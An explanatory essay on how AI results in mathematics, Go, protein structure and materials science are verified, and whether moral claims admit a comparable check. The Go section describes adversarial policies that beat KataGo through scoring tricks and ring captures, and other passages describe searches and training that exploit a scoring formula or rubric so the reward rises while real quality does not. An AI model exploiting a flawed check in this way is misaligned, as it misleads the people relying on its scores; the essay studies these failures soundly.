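# How AI discoveries in mathematics and science are verified, and whether moral claims could be

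## What a verifier is, and why ethics seems to lack one

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have produced results in mathematics and the sciences that surprised specialists, who have accepted many of them because they could check the results independently. A game ends in a win or a loss, a laboratory measures the shape of a protein, a computer runs a program and records a score, and a proof checker goes through a proof one step at a time. It is much less clear whether anything comparable exists for moral claims.

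Suppose that an AI system outputs a proof of a statement that most mathematicians in the field think is false. They can write the proof in a formal language and run a checker such as Lean, a program that tests each step. Now suppose that the system outputs an argument that raising animals for food is a grave wrong. It is unclear what comparable check anyone could run. Readers can look for a fallacy, compare the conclusion with their own convictions, or find out what other people think. But a valid argument may start from false premises, and if this one is right, most people's convictions are mistaken and make a poor test.

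### The vocabulary of checking

A *generator* is whatever produces a candidate answer, such as a move, a structure, a program, a proof or a moral claim. A *verifier* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate without having to trust the generator. The *specification* is the exact statement of what a candidate must satisfy to pass. In Sudoku, it is the rule that every row, column and box must contain each digit once.

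Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, express the same idea in terms of sets. Each question has a set of correct answers, and verifying a response means deciding whether it belongs to that set. They assume that every response has a truth value that someone can determine, since otherwise the set is not well defined. This assumption is uncontroversial for sums, but it is a large part of what philosophers dispute in ethics.

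A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong candidate. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a procedure that rejects everything is sound but useless. A good verifier must also accept most correct candidates.

An *objective score* is a number computed by a fixed rule, so anyone who applies the rule gets the same result. A score ranks candidates, whereas a verifier accepts or rejects them. Choosing a pass mark turns a score into a verifier, but the score doesn't determine where the pass mark should be. A score can also be objective without being relevant. For example, an essay's word count is an objective score, but it doesn't measure the essay's quality.

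The *generator-verifier gap* is the difference in difficulty between finding a good answer and recognising one, and it is favourable when recognising is easier. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap in a measurable form for language models. G is the average quality of a single response from a model, and V(N) is the average quality of the response that the same model picks as best out of N attempts. The model has a gap if V(N) − G is greater than zero for some N. When two small models wrote short fiction, the picked story beat a single attempt more than half the time from N = 2 upwards, and the advantage grew with N. The researchers used a stronger language model, GPT-5.2, to judge quality, so this result shows that the small models' choices tend to agree with the large model's, but not that the stories were good. They turned to human readers to assess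 quality when they later trained a model on such choices.

A verifier or a score can exist even when checking an answer is no easier than finding one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), gives examples of both. Anyone can verify the sum of two 900-digit numbers with complete certainty, but the check takes about as much work as the addition. A new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to propose but years to test on a population, even if everyone agrees on which health outcomes to count.

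### One number, factored and checked

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. To find them by trial division, someone divides it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The search can stop at the square root, just under 93, because at least one of the two factors must be no larger than that. There are 24 primes below 93, and only the last of them, 89, divides 8,633, which gives 97 as the other factor. Checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication.

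With larger numbers the difference becomes enormous. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that the security of the internet depends on this difference, because a computer can confirm a proposed solution in a split second, while finding one is practically impossible. He concludes that an unreliable generator can be acceptable when its output is easy to check. Students of differential equations already work this way. They can check a solution by substituting it into the equation, however strange the trick they used to find it.

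The example also shows that a verifier checks only what the specification asks for. If the specification asks for two whole numbers whose product is 8,633, the verifier correctly accepts 1 × 8,633, and the mistake lies with whoever wrote the specification. Requiring both numbers to exceed 1 rules out that answer. Requiring primes takes slightly more computation, since the verifier must also divide 89 and 97 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 to confirm that they are prime.

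### Wei's claim about training

Answers that are easy to check also help developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and developers strengthen whatever earned a reward, which a verifier can supply. Wei concludes that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls the "verifier's law". He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Willison (2025) reproduces a similar view from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who considers verifiability the most predictive feature of a task now.

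Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check a solution in seconds, they can check many at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. Developers can sometimes create these properties in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests for a program.

Wei's "law" generalises from the history of AI benchmarks, but he points out that tests without most of these properties would have struggled to become popular, so that history is a selected sample. The law also depends heavily on the check tracking quality. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, therefore set a stricter standard, under which a verifier must be sound, use few resources, and be robust when a generator is trained to exploit it. They hold that such verifiers exist today only for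 formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games.

A small experiment of theirs shows why the last condition matters. The task was to recover a hidden four-step arithmetic program. One verifier ran each candidate on eight inputs and counted the correct outputs. The other was a statistical formula that predicted this count from surface features, such as which operations appeared next to each other. A single random candidate had an average true score of 0.079 out of 1. When the researchers kept the top-rated of 2,048 candidates, the true score rose to 0.831 with the verifier that ran the programs. With the formula, the true score improved up to about 512 candidates and then fell back to 0.104, even as the formula's ratings of the programs it chose kept rising. The formula was a fully objective score, but a large enough search found programs that it overrated. In a bigger version, the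 true score levelled off instead of collapsing, so how much it falls depends on the setting. Motwani and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a model against a fixed rubric, a written list of grading criteria. The reward rose steadily, but the stories did not consistently improve.

The first item on Wei's list, "objective truth", is the difficult one for ethics. Wei explains it as everyone agreeing what good solutions are. In Sudoku, truth and agreement coincide, but a moral claim that contradicts common opinion would fail Wei's test even if it were correct.

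### Is checking easier than finding?

Some researchers think that checking an answer is almost always easier than producing one. Jan Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, calls this a very general principle. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they could not build. Tests reported in *Hard2Verify* (2025) give some evidence for the principle in hard mathematics. Three language models judged the steps of their own solutions, and the share they judged correctly was higher than the share they had got right when solving the problems. A model that approved every step would have had equal shares, so the models did catch some of their own errors. Leike allows for exceptions in cryptography, and he doubts that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good.

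John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), rejects the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He traces the intuition to a class of problems called NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these are hard to solve. But NP includes only problems chosen for being easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample concerns computer programs that eventually stop. Writing such a program is trivial, but no algorithm can correctly determine whether every given program will stop.

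In several replies to his post, people object that this compares unlike tasks. The writer needs only one program and can choose an easy one, while the checker has to handle every program that anyone might submit. A commenter suggested a cleaner case where checking is harder than producing, using numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. Producing 8,633 again takes only one multiplication, 89 by 97. To confirm that it is such a product, given only the number, someone has to find the factors, which can take 24 divisions.

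The asymmetry reverses again once the person who produced the number supplies its factors. Another commenter made this the main objection to Wentworth, arguing that verifying means checking the support offered for an answer, so a checker may refuse any answer whose support is missing or too hard to follow. A further reply made the point using complexity theory. For a fixed yes-or-no problem and a free choice of proof method, checking is never harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem.

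These replies answer the counterexample fairly well, but they do less to address a worry raised later in the thread about candidates built to deceive. If someone points to a security flaw in software, a programmer can usually confirm it, if necessary by carrying out the attack. Confirming that the software has no flaws is much harder, and a long run of confirmed and repaired flaws does not establish it. Many moral verdicts are hard to confirm for the same reason. To call a practice wrong all things considered is to claim that no further consideration would justify it, and nobody can directly show that no such consideration exists.

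Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which sets out his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Some readers complained that he had confused the claim that checking is easier than finding with the claim that checking is easy. The difference matters for ethics because people might be better at recognising good moral arguments than at producing them, but still be bad at recognising them.

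The discussion there also considered how to choose the best refrigerator for a person by that person's own long-term values. Nobody can write down the condition that the best refrigerator must meet. A formal proof that a certain model is best would not help, because the buyer could not tell whether its assumptions about those values were correct. One participant replied that the main obstacle is that nobody has stated the task as a problem a computer could work on, not the difficulty of computing an answer. The specification, in the sense used above, is missing, and the same seems true of the claim about raising animals for food.

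### What would make a moral claim true

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps between generating an answer and verifying it. There is a truth to measure factual and computational answers against, but aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively. What, if anything, makes a moral claim true determines which of these three cases moral judgement most resembles.

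The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The version that matters most for verification adds that they are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. If realism is right, there are moral facts, but people may not be able to find out what they are. Similarly, the factors of 8,633 were 89 and 97 before anyone had a method for finding them.

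*Naturalist moral realism* holds that moral facts are natural facts, open to empirical study. Observation could then count for or against a moral claim, much as it does in the sciences. One way to explain "natural" is as "known scientifically", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* notes that philosophers disagree sharply about which methods count as scientific.

According to *constructivism*, moral truth depends on what agents would accept under specified ideal conditions, such as being fully informed and impartial. Those conditions would provide a kind of specification, but no one can put real people in them and record what they accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes minimal realism, on which some moral claims are true, from robust realism, on which moral facts are also objective. Constructivism fits minimal realism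 better. Philosophers who reject even minimal realism hold either that moral sentences do not state facts or that none of them is true. On either view, a verifier of moral truth would have nothing to accept.

### Five questions for every case

Games, proteins, programs, proofs and moral arguments differ so much that comparing them requires asking the same five questions about every case below. These questions are easy to answer for the factoring example.

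1. What does the verifier check? It checks whether the two numbers multiply to 8,633, and ignores how anyone found them.
2. What fixes the standard? Arithmetic does, together with the wording of the specification.
3. What does checking cost? One multiplication, plus a few divisions if the factors must be prime.
4. How could a wrong claim pass? Through a loose specification, as with 1 × 8,633, or through a slip in the multiplication.
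5. What must people still judge? Whether the specification asks for what they wanted, and whether the factors of 8,633 are worth having.

It is unclear what a verifier should check for the claim that raising animals for food is wrong. Someone could check the logic of an argument for the claim, the facts it cites about animals, or the number of people who accept its conclusion. Each check has a standard and takes some effort. But an argument could pass all three and still have a false conclusion, because its moral premises could be widely believed but false.

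## AlphaGo's move 37 and the test of winning

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Lee had predicted he would win in a landslide, but he lost four games to one.

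AlphaGo played black in game two. Its move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, where players usually avoid it because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. Envisioning's *Move 37* reports that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, and that AlphaGo estimated the probability of a human playing it at roughly 1 in 10,000. According to a textbook chapter from Manning, one commentator, the professional Michael Redmond, lifted the stone off his demonstration board and looked around as if to confirm that it belonged there. Lee studied the board for 12 minutes before replying, and he resigned after 211 moves. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw the move, which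 convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

### How AlphaGo found the move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations. The *policy network* suggested moves. It first learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million moves in online games. DeepMind then trained a version of it further by playing it against earlier versions of itself and making it more likely to choose the moves that led to wins. The *value network* learned from self-play games to predict the winner from any position.

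AlphaGo simulated many continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it followed the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo used the value network and a quick playout to the end of the game to estimate who would win. It then used this estimate to update Q for every move along the way. After the simulations, it played the move it had simulated most often.

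With this formula, the search could settle on a move that human players would almost never choose. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.5 and another a probability of 0.0001. After the search has tried the first move 4,999 times, that move's bonus has fallen to 0.5/5,000 = 0.0001 (leaving out a factor common to both moves), which equals the bonus of the second move before anyone has tried it. From then on, the choice between them depends mostly on how the simulations turn out. The figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore measures how unusual move 37 was and doesn't measure how good it was.

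AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, a slightly different goal from the one commentators often had in mind. Given a choice between an 80% chance of winning by 20 points and a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half, it would take the second. Some of its moves looked slack to professionals for this reason.

### What the win confirmed

It is easy to check who won a finished game of Go. Under the Chinese rules used in Seoul, each player counts their own stones on the board and the empty points they surround. White gets 7.5 extra points to make up for moving second, and the half point prevents a tie. The count takes a few minutes, and anyone who does it correctly gets the same answer. Professionals found move 37 strange, but their opinion had no bearing on who won under these rules.

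In practice nobody counted the score, because all five games ended in resignation. AlphaGo resigned if it estimated its chance of winning at less than 20%. A resignation is a judgement, but the player who makes it gives up the game, and can play on to the end if in doubt.

A win is much weaker evidence about any single move. AlphaGo won game five despite making what Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, called a "bad mistake" early on, so a win doesn't show that every move in the game was good.

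There is still a fact about whether a move is a mistake. From any position, one of the players can win if both play perfectly from then on, and a move is a mistake if it turns a winning position into a losing one. But this can be hard to determine. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) proves that deciding who wins from a given position is "complete for exponential space" when the board can be any size and the record of earlier positions, which matter because the rules restrict repetition, is compressed. This means the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with an exponentially growing amount of memory. It therefore lies outside NP, so in general there is no short proof of who wins that a checker could quickly go through.

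That theorem implies little about one particular board. Nobody can expect a proof about move 37 on the full board, since even small boards are difficult. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, has produced opening books for small boards. Its analysis may be close to perfect on a 7 by 7 board. On 9 by 9, KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* describes some openings as apparently worse for Black, but the program still gives Black a 20–25% chance of winning and cannot prove that these openings lose.

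Players can instead start many games from the same position, with and without the move, and compare the results, or they can analyze the position with a stronger program. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have exchanged a pair of moves elsewhere first and then played the same shoulder hit. This is good evidence that the move was sound, particularly because KataGo learned by playing against itself and not by copying human games. But KataGo uses the same general method as AlphaGo, so both programs could make the same mistake. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about training KataGo, lists unusual shapes and large-scale fights among the weaknesses of modern Go programs.

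Even if the move was sound, it may not have been the only good one. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey points out that training involves several sources of randomness, so a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might have played a different move.

### Lee's move 78

Lee won game four with a move that surprised people just as much. Commentators had begun to think his position hopeless when he wedged a white stone into the centre at move 78. Gu Li, another top professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it. AlphaGo replied badly while still estimating its chance of winning at 70%. Eight moves later, that estimate fell sharply. AlphaGo then made a series of very poor moves and resigned after move 180.

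Later analysts judged this move less favorably than move 37. A history of AlphaGo published by O'Reilly recounts a talk that Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, gave in June 2016. Huang said that AlphaGo had been ahead until move 78, and that after the team repaired the weakness, the program answered the move correctly and kept its advantage. If he was right, the move won because this version of AlphaGo could not find the correct answer, not because it turned a losing position into a winning one.

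Both players won a game after playing a move that astonished professionals, but only AlphaGo's move seems to hold up against the best replies. No one could have learned this from the results of the two games alone. Huang's evidence is also limited, because it comes from a repaired version of the program that lost and from a member of the team that built it.

### Strong programs that lose to weak opponents

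Lee found a gap in AlphaGo's play during a game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such gaps systematically. They trained an "adversary", a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could look up what KataGo's network would do in any position but could not see the network's internal settings.

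Their first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. It scattered stones in KataGo's territory that any human player would regard as lost, then passed when KataGo did, which ended the game. Human players normally agree to remove such stones before counting, and KataGo would then have won. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained to use, the stones stayed on the board, so the territory around them did not count for KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Whether those wins count depends on which version of the rules is the specification.

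After the researchers blocked that trick, a second adversary found a weakness that does not depend on the scoring rules. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until a move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware.

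The adversary was a weak Go player. It lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo, which beats professionals. A win rate is an average over the opponents a player has faced. KataGo had faced strong human players and many copies of itself, and neither group played like the adversary.

Other Go programs had the same weakness, although the adversary was much less effective against them. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to win, without a computer's help, more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones.

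Repairs turned out to be difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions with such rings to its training. The updated program defended well against the original adversary, but a retrained one beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games, even with 65,536 positions searched per move. Another adversary found a new trick that involved no ring.
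- The researchers trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender, then beat it in 81% of games at a lower search setting.
- They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too.

According to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, the defences increased the computing power needed to find a successful attack. But each defended program's nearly perfect record against the attacks it had trained on did not predict how it would do against new attacks.

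The rules of Go worked properly throughout the ring attacks, since KataGo did lose those games. The mistake was to infer that a program judges positions correctly because it has beaten everyone it has played.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People can learn from a program's play without a proof that it is right. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) deliberately tried to do this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that mastered chess purely by playing against itself. They cite move 37 as an example of what people might learn from such systems.

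The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's network that corresponded to concepts, and kept the concepts that were new to human chess and teachable. They gave four grandmasters 36 to 48 puzzles each, using chess positions that illustrated these concepts. The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in further positions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better in the final phase than in the first.

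The study was small, with four players and a few dozen puzzles each, and some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier puzzles. More importantly, an answer counted as "correct" if it matched the move AlphaZero would have played. AlphaZero's record makes it a reasonable teacher, but KataGo also had an excellent record and still made serious mistakes. The scores show that the grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero more often, which is evidence that its concepts can be taught. The researchers would need results from actual games to tell whether the grandmasters also became better at chess.

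### Does morality have a win condition?

Go has a *win condition*, a rule that determines which player has won in each final position. This made the dispute over move 37 tractable. Professionals could doubt the move, programs could analyse it and researchers could attack the programs, but the question was always who would win.

People could write down a win condition for morality, such as a rule that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare. But the verdict on raising animals for food would depend heavily on whose welfare the rule counts. The practice may well pass if the rule counts only human welfare, but it probably fails if the suffering of pigs and chickens gets the same weight as similar human suffering. Much of the disagreement here is about how much animals matter, so whoever wrote the rule would have settled the question before anyone measured welfare.

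The same kind of stipulation is harmless in Go, because the rules create the game. Two players who prefer different ways of counting the score can pick one before they start, and neither is wrong about what Go is. But people who disagree about whether animals matter morally think they are giving different answers to the same question, and they can't settle it by agreeing to adopt one person's standard.

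A stipulated condition is more useful when people already share a goal. If a hospital's staff agree that they want to reduce deaths from infection, they can compare two procedures by counting the deaths under each. This shows which procedure serves the goal better, but not whether they have the right goal.

If moral realism is true, a stipulated win condition might happen to match the moral facts, but we would need some other way to check moral claims to find out whether it does. Constructivism comes closer to providing a win condition, since it holds that a moral claim is correct if suitably idealised agents would accept it. But someone still has to define an ideal agent, and a definition that requires equal concern for animals presupposes an answer to the moral question of how much animals matter.

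## AlphaFold and the test of laboratory measurement

Checking a claim about a protein's shape means measuring the protein, because its shape does not depend on rules that people invented, as the result of a game of Go does.

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps to determine what the protein does. Biologists know the sequences of billions of proteins, but they can't determine the shape directly from the sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind that predicts the shape from the sequence, a problem that had been open for more than 50 years. The network compares the sequence with those of related proteins. If the amino acids at two positions tend to change together across these proteins, they are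 probably close to each other in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 uses such clues to infer which amino acids are close together, then predicts a position for each atom and refines the prediction by passing it through the network again.

Laboratories often determine a protein's shape by X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and record how the rays scatter. They use this pattern to compute a map of where the electrons are, then fit a model of the atoms into the map. Determining a single structure can take months or years. By 2021 researchers had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, which they share through a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

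### A blind competition

Researchers have tested prediction methods every two years since 1994 in a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction). The organisers collect structures that laboratories have recently determined but not published, or are about to determine. They release only the sequences, and teams typically have three weeks to send in predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* explains that the test is double blind, because the teams don't know the structures and the assessors don't know which team made which prediction.

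The main score is the *global distance test*, or GDT. Assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure and look at one carbon atom in the backbone of each amino acid. They find the percentages of these atoms that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions, and the GDT score is the average of the four. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If the percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is 335/4, or about 84. An atom within 1 Å counts towards all four percentages, so a prediction in which every atom is 0.9 Å out of place scores 100, the same as a perfect one.

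In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* describes as in the range of experimental structures. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), who ran a rival team, list average scores over 92 protein domains (sections of a protein that assessors score separately) in *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction*. AlphaFold 2 averaged 88.0, and the runner-up, a group called BAKER, averaged 67.0. The difference was largest on the hardest targets, where AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, meaning that most details were right, while the second-best predictions scored below 60 and had only the overall arrangement right.

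The results were good enough to arouse suspicion. At a meeting in August 2020, when the assessors knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427, one of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". In response, a laboratory mentioned that it had diffraction data for another protein, a receptor from a microbe's cell membrane, and entered the protein as a target. AlphaFold 2 scored about 80 on it, and the next best groups scored about 55.

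Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the project, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, an overview of the 2024 round, reports that the best predictions for single protein chains improved slightly between 2020 and 2022 and almost not at all between 2022 and 2024, even though DeepMind had introduced AlphaFold 3 by then. The best predictions probably already agree with experiments about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Past that point, CASP cannot show whether a new method is better.

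### A slow check with authority

Checking a predicted protein structure takes much longer than producing it, the reverse of the factoring example. AlphaFold 2 needs about one minute on a graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids, and about two hours for one with 2,500, plus some time to search for related sequences. Measuring a structure in the laboratory can take years, so the generator-verifier gap is unfavourable.

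Biologists accept the measurement anyway because it is independent of the prediction. A quick check that relied on AlphaFold 2 itself would have been much cheaper but would have provided very little evidence. X-rays scatter according to where the atoms are, whatever anyone has predicted. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that moral observations do not depend on moral facts in a comparable way.

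CASP also avoids most of the cost of measurement, because laboratories measure the structures for their own research and the organisers only have to persuade them to wait before publishing. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on earlier measurements, using structures released up to April 2018. Wei counted fast checking among the properties that make a task easy to train on. Predicted protein structures could not be checked quickly, but decades of slow measurements had produced a large set of known structures to train on.

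A new laboratory structure may not be a fully independent test of AlphaFold, because laboratories now use its predictions to determine structures. A diffraction experiment records how strong the scattered rays are but not their phases (how the waves line up), and researchers need both to compute the electron density map. They can estimate the phases from a model that closely resembles the protein. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where AlphaFold predictions worked, including some where every model derived from the Protein Data Bank had failed. Each success is some evidence that the prediction was close. But if the analysis begins with a prediction, some of the prediction's errors might survive in the finished structure.

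### Confidence in predictions nobody has checked

AlphaFold predictions are available for about 200 million protein sequences, far more than laboratories could measure. AlphaFold gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, the pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), to help biologists decide which predictions to rely on.

The score estimates the lDDT, which can be computed only with a measured structure. To compute the lDDT, researchers take the pairs of atoms that are close together in the measured structure. They find the share of those distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and average the four shares. Because the lDDT uses only short distances, a section of the protein can score well even if the prediction misplaces the whole section relative to the rest.

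*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that, during training, a small part of the network learned to predict the lDDT by comparing AlphaFold's output with known crystal structures. For a new protein, the same part estimates the lDDT without a measured structure.

Such a score is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that predictions with a given score are on average as accurate as the score indicates. Jumper and colleagues tested this on 10,795 protein chains whose structures became public after the training data ended. The line that best fitted the results was

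lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17.

Chains with a pLDDT of 90 therefore had an average lDDT of about 88.6. The correlation between the two scores was 0.76, which means the predictions for many chains were noticeably more or less accurate than their pLDDT suggested. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* also reports good calibration for single amino acids, based on about 2.76 million of them.

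After this check, a biologist can use the score on a protein that nobody has measured. DeepMind describes scores of 90 or more as very high confidence and scores below 50 as very low. DeepMind's predictions cover 98.5% of human proteins, but only 36% of the amino acids in them score above 90, and 42% score below 70. A biologist might design an experiment around the high-scoring parts of a protein and disregard the rest. Many of the low-scoring regions probably have no fixed shape and therefore no single structure to predict.

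### Where confident predictions are wrong

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) examined how often confident predictions conflict with experimental data. Most earlier tests had compared AlphaFold's predictions with the atomic models in the Protein Data Bank, which are themselves interpretations of electron maps. This study also compared 102 predictions directly with the maps.

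They computed the maps without the archived models but started from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The archived models still matched the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. This gives some reassurance that the measurements are independent, because the data could reveal errors in the predictions the analysis started from.

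The team also measured how far backbone atoms were from their positions in the archived models. For comparison, they did the same for pairs of structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

| What was compared | Median difference | Atoms more than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Predictions with pLDDT of 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Predictions with pLDDT of 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
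| Predictions with pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal forms of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Errors become larger and more common as the confidence score falls, as they should. But even at the highest confidence level, about one atom in ten was more than 2 Å from its position in the archived model. The last row suggests that protein flexibility explains some but not all of these discrepancies.

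The predicted side chains, which stick out from the backbone and often carry out a protein's chemical functions, also contained errors. Among those with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% differed substantially from the archived model and 7% clearly conflicted with the map. Only 2% conflicted between two crystal forms of the same protein. Of the 733 amino acids that the original publications specifically discussed, 53 (also 7%) conflicted with the maps.

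These findings fit DeepMind's own estimates of AlphaFold's errors, so they don't show that the score is badly calibrated. But even "very high confidence" predictions can contain errors that matter for some purposes. An error of 1 Å may be harmless when comparing distantly related proteins but serious when studying exactly how a drug molecule binds. AlphaFold 2 also does not account for bound molecules or the protein's surroundings, so it cannot be expected to correctly predict details that depend on them. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating its predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirming such details by experiment.

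The CASP results look more favourable partly because the overview used the closest prediction from any team, and partly because GDT does not count errors below 1 Å. Terwilliger and colleagues tested one program's standard output with a finer measure.

### The A-Lab dispute

CASP separates the people who measure a structure from those who predict it. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, did both jobs. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a way to make materials that had existed only as predictions.

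The researchers chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable but that were missing from the main database of known inorganic crystals. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured each product by X-ray diffraction, which gives peaks that depend on how the atoms are arranged. A neural network used these peaks to identify the substances in the product. A second program then adjusted a calculated pattern to match the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. If the result was poor, the A-Lab tried another recipe.

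The original claim was that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Researchers made two more by regrinding and reheating samples themselves.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the published diffraction data and concluded that none of the 43 materials was new. The 43 consisted of 36 that the A-Lab's team had classed as successes and seven that made up less than half of their samples. Leeman and colleagues found problems with the analysis of 35 of the 36 successes, some of which had more than one:

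- In 18 cases the calculated pattern matched the data so badly that it could not identify the material.
- In 24 cases nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a known disordered version of the compound existed.
- In eight cases the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- Three materials were already in the database.

Much of the dispute is about whether the materials were ordered or disordered. A crystal containing magnesium and nickel is ordered if each element has its own fixed positions, and disordered if the two share the same positions at random. The database of predictions that the A-Lab used contains only ordered structures, so a known disordered material can appear in it as a new ordered one. For one compound, Mg₃NiO₄, the predicted order would have produced extra peaks in the X-ray diffraction pattern, but the measured pattern lacked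 them. For others, diffraction could hardly have settled the question. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so ordered and disordered arrangements of the two give nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues think that the A-Lab's compound of lead, tin and antimony was a known disordered material related to the pigment Naples yellow.

Szymanski and colleagues responded with an *Author Correction*, which *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates to 2026. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They then reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 and judging the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis. Szymanski and colleagues also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They retitled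 the paper *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and acknowledged that, for many of the targets, earlier reports describe the same or closely related compositions.

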